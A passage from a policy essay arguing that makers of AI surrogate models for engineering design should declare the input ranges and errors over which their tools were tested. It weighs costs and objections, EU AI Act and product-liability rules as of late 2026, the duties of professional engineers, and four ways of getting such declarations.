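A plausible but wrong simulation can do great harm. In 1991 the concrete base of the Sleipner A oil platform sank in a Norwegian fjord during a test, a loss of about $700 million. Investigators traced the sinking to a finite element analysis that had underestimated shear stresses by 47%, which left some walls too weak. That analysis used a conventional solver with a poor mesh. Public evidence of comparable losses from learned surrogates is thin, partly because the tools are new and engineers mostly use them for early work. The case for a duty to declare the range rests more on many small errors than on disasters.

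*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate that complying with the AI Act's rules for certain high-risk systems costs €23,850 to €40,400 per system. A declaration is only a small part of those rules, but even if it cost €40,400, it would pay for itself by preventing nine errors of €5,000 each. A maker with 1,000 customers would reach that total if nine of them each avoided one error, while a maker with only five customers would need each to avoid one or two.

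Testing a tool costs more than writing the declaration. The specimen declaration for the cooling surrogate relied on meter readings from 14 buildings and on 600 test simulations, which would cost 120,000 at the earlier price of 200 per solver run. A competent developer needs most of those simulations anyway, but the measurements are a real extra cost. It makes sense to separate a duty to state what the maker has and hasn't tested, which is cheap for everyone, from a duty to test widely, which is expensive and proportionate only where errors can do serious harm.

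### Objections

A declared limit marks where the evidence stops, as it does for fire models, so it doesn't have to coincide with a change in the physics. Some engineers would still object that no exact boundary exists, because error usually grows gradually and a slope of 31 degrees is hardly different from one of 30. This objection is stronger for shape, which a short list of numbers can't describe. For shape, a maker may only be able to name the kinds in the data, show examples and report the errors for each kind, as NVIDIA does for six classes of car.

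A second worry is that lawyers will write the declarations. In 2014 Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen reported that only one or two in every thousand people shopping for software online opened the licence agreement. If makers could meet the requirement by writing "results are indicative and users must verify them", it would produce more text that few people read, and would shift the blame to users without giving them any information.

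Requiring a numerical limit in a named field, with a measured error next to it, would make boilerplate difficult because the maker would be stating something that could be false. A regulator can also hold a maker to its advertising. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose depends partly on the maker's promotional and sales materials, so a maker can't easily advertise a tool for final design and then restrict it to "inspiration" in the small print.

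Designers worry instead that narrow envelopes will discourage exploration. Early in a project an architect may want to try thirty odd shapes, and a tool that rejects most of them is useless. A generator that must stay inside the envelope would also tend to produce buildings like those in the data, which could exclude a better design. However, the envelope depends on the use, so a maker can declare a wide one for sketching, where mistakes do little harm, and a narrow one for sizing. Outside both, the tool can mark the result as untested or start a solver.

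Makers also say that their training data are trade secrets, but most declarations reveal little about the data. NVIDIA's usability guide, for example, shows no training shapes. Disclosure is harder when a small dataset comes from one client, because an entry such as "one electric van, 5.1 metres long" could reveal an unreleased product. A maker could report that range more coarsely, or test the model on public reference shapes and publish those errors instead. Even when a maker can justify keeping the designs secret, it should still disclose which conditions nobody tested, such as steep sites.

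Better models would still need a declared range. Some already generalise well, but Transolver did so on new motors and not on new steel slabs, and only a test could reveal the difference. If a future model is accurate on every kind of car, its maker can run the tests and declare a wide range, which would be a selling point. More capable AI should also reduce the work of making a declaration, because agents can set up and run the test simulations. And even a better model can't determine which country's annex applies if that information is missing from the project file.

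The hardest objection to answer is that a stated range gives false assurance. The two crash simulations with large errors were inside every limit on part thickness, so marking them as valid would have made matters worse. In the earlier example of 100 designs with 10 bad predictions, an engineer with no declaration who runs the solver on 30 designs chosen at random would miss 7 bad ones on average. Checking only the 20 designs that the tool flags would miss 3, but if the flags are no better than chance, it would miss 8 on average. In that case the declaration does harm by replacing the engineer's own checks.

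A declaration should state both the range and the tool's error within it, and makers should have to publish how many bad predictions their checks miss. Users should also keep checking a few designs at random. These measures reduce the risk that users will trust a bad prediction, but people who see that a design has passed the tool's checks will probably still check less than they should.

### What EU law requires in December 2026

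The AI Act imposes a similar duty, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires the provider to supply instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy found in testing, and "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect that accuracy. When appropriate, the provider must also specify the input data or describe the training and test sets. Under that wording, the maker of a wind tool could hardly leave out slope, since it is foreseeable that architects will build on hillsides. But the provider can meet the requirement in prose, and doesn't have to give separate errors for each region or supply a file that a program can check.

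The duty doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it in July 2026. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products regulated under the laws in Annex I. Cooley, a law firm, notes that systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Whether retraining a surrogate on new data would count as such a change is likely to be disputed.

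Late technical standards were a main reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

Most engineering design software appears to fall outside the high-risk class. One way into the class is through regulated products such as lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices. The AI system must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a safety component as something that is, or is intended to be, part of the product. They give the example of AI that optimises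 combustion in a household gas appliance to improve efficiency, which counts as a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide.

Suppose a manufacturer instead uses a surrogate in its design office to shape the burner, and an error in the surrogate leads to the same carbon monoxide. The surrogate never becomes part of the appliance, so on the Commission's description it isn't a safety component. This is an inference, because none of the Commission's examples is a design or simulation tool. It also relies on draft guidelines from May, which predate the final amendments. Those amendments slightly strengthen the inference for performance tools. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the adopted text, includes a new rule that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation is not a safety component, unless its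 failure would endanger health and safety.

Buildings are not on the list of regulated products, so a wind or structural tool for architects is not a component of a regulated product. Cars and aircraft are listed, but in a part where the laws of their own sectors govern AI and Article 13 doesn't apply directly. The July amendments moved machinery to that part too.

The other route that might matter is critical infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) says that the AI must be a safety component, its use must concern the management and operation of the infrastructure, and the operator must be an officially designated "critical entity". All three conditions must hold. In the European Commission's draft examples, a system that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges is high-risk because it helps prevent collapse. Its maker will have to state the conditions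 that affect its accuracy. The maker of a surrogate model used to size the same bridge's beams apparently won't have to, because design comes before management and operation.

Some surrogates will be covered. For example, if a manufacturer built the tendon-robot model into the controller of a surgical robot, the model would be part of a medical device, and its failure could injure a patient.

Under the amended Act, when another company turns an AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must also tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes". A provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. That gives toolmakers a reason to add a blanket exclusion to their terms, which is the boilerplate that critics of declarations expect.

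### Liability after the harm

The new Product Liability Directive applies after someone has been hurt. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault, and the law firm Covington (2025) lists the inclusion of AI and other software among the directive's main changes. Under Recital 13, in the copy published by Lexaris, software is a product even when customers only reach it through the cloud, and AI providers count as manufacturers. The directive therefore covers a surrogate model, but probably not a downloaded table of drag coefficients, because information is not a product.

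The Directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Each country must write it into national law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so and that twelve more had drafts. If a country misses the deadline, its courts will generally keep applying the old national law in disputes between private parties.

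The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) lets people claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes. A pedestrian knocked over by a gust outside a badly designed tower might have a claim, but the developer who has to pay for a windbreak does not, and neither does an engineering firm that loses 5,000 on a bad prediction. Most of the losses that a declared range would prevent therefore remain a matter of contract.

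Even the pedestrian would have to connect the injury to the software through the decisions of an architect and perhaps a wind consultant. According to the European Parliament's summary, the maker of a defective component is liable when a manufacturer has integrated it into a product. A design tool is not integrated into the tower, but the pedestrian could argue that the tool is itself a defective product. No court has yet decided such a case under the new rules.

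The Directive could still push makers towards declaring a range. Courts consider the instructions and the reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether a product is defective, so a clear limit helps the maker, though perhaps not if many users foreseeably ignore it. Reed Smith points out that the maker can't contract out of this liability. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

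A court can order a tool maker to hand over its test records, so a cautious maker may avoid tests that could reveal failures. Requiring makers to list the conditions they haven't tested would remove some of the advantage of not testing.

### The engineer who signs

Opponents of a duty to declare the range can argue that the professional who uses a tool is already responsible for every result. The American Society of Civil Engineers takes this view in its policy statement on AI, which states that AI can't be held accountable and can't replace a professional engineer's judgement. In the UK, the Institution of Structural Engineers requires its members to work within their competence, which reasonably includes judging whether a program suits the job.

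The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers, another American body, has applied the principle to the case of an engineer who used AI-assisted software to produce design documents and reviewed them only briefly. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board found that the engineer had failed to keep "responsible charge", the direct control and supervision that a licensed engineer owes to the work. It did not object to the use of the software as such.

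Engineers can't discover through careful review, as they could a missing handrail, that a surrogate's training data contained no slopes above 20 degrees. Someone has to tell them, or they have to repeat the calculation with a solver, in which case the surrogate has saved no time. Engineers can't exercise judgement about a range that nobody has stated, so their professional duty is a reason to require makers to state it. McGrattan and Myers divided the work between developer and user in much the same way for fire models.

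RICS, the professional body for surveyors, has gone furthest in turning this into a procedure. Its standard on the responsible use of AI, which took effect on 9 March 2026, requires surveying firms to question suppliers before buying an AI system and surveyors to record in writing how reliable they judge its outputs to be. RICS can discipline its members but not software companies, so a supplier that declines to answer risks only losing the sale.

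### Four ways to get declarations

| Option | Who does most of the work | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary model cards | Makers who choose to, and users who check the rest | Makers of the weakest tools have the least reason to publish |
| Condition of purchase | Large buyers, who write and enforce the terms | Small firms lack bargaining power, and buyers ask for different things |
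| Standard for safety-critical use | Standards committees, makers, and firms that must prove compliance | The standard takes years, and tools sold for sketching get used for final design |
| Legal duty on all tools | Every maker, and an authority that checks them | Boilerplate, and a burden on small makers and researchers |

Voluntary model cards have been tried the longest, and only about one in six models on Hugging Face has its limitations documented. Competition makes this worse. If one company publishes that its tool is accurate to within 5% for a third of SUVs and its rival advertises "robust and accurate" predictions, a buyer may well choose the rival. Downloads rose moderately after a Hugging Face employee added detailed cards to 42 models, which is some evidence that disclosure can attract users. But those cards made free models easier to use, so the result may not apply to commercial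 tools, where admitting a limit can lose a sale.

Buyers can move much faster than legislators. A carmaker could refuse to buy any surrogate model that comes without error figures for each body style, a machine-readable file of its limits and notice of every retraining. McCann FitzGerald notes that operators of critical infrastructure can use procurement documents to require compliance with the high-risk rules without revealing that they are designated entities. An architect with two employees has no such bargaining power with Autodesk. Small firms would benefit only if toolmakers gave every customer the declaration they had written for their largest ones, which would cost them almost nothing.

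A standard for safety-critical use concentrates the expense where errors do the most harm, as NFPA 805 does for fire models in nuclear plants. No such standard exists yet for surrogates, as the state of ASME's VVUQ 70 shows, and Europe's experience with AI standards suggests that one will take a long time. It would also leave out most early design, even though a wind map made for a first sketch can end up in a planning report.

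A legal duty on all tools is the only option that would cover the suppliers small architects use. If that duty required full validation, it would drive out small makers and researchers who share their models, and many of the remaining makers would declare ranges too narrow to be useful. The AI Act already makes some allowance for both groups by letting small companies provide simpler documentation and exempting free and open-source tools from some supplier duties.

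The two duties separated earlier could be combined. The law could require every commercial maker to state, in a standard file, which outputs the tool predicts, the range of each input in its training data, the conditions it has been tested under, the measured errors, and the relevant conditions that haven't been tested. A maker could lawfully answer "none" in any field except the first two, but a false answer would be an offence. Standards and large buyers could then require measured error, joint limits and automatic checks for final design and safety decisions.

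A light duty of this kind would have required Autodesk to disclose the steepest terrain in its training data, or admit that it hadn't recorded it. ThitipatP still wouldn't have had a reliable wind map, but an architect with a hillside plot would have learned more from either disclosure than from the current help pages. The duty's main weakness is enforcement, because an authority would need engineers who can rerun a maker's tests. The authority could start with the easiest check, which is to send each tool a few designs outside its declared range and see whether it responds differently.
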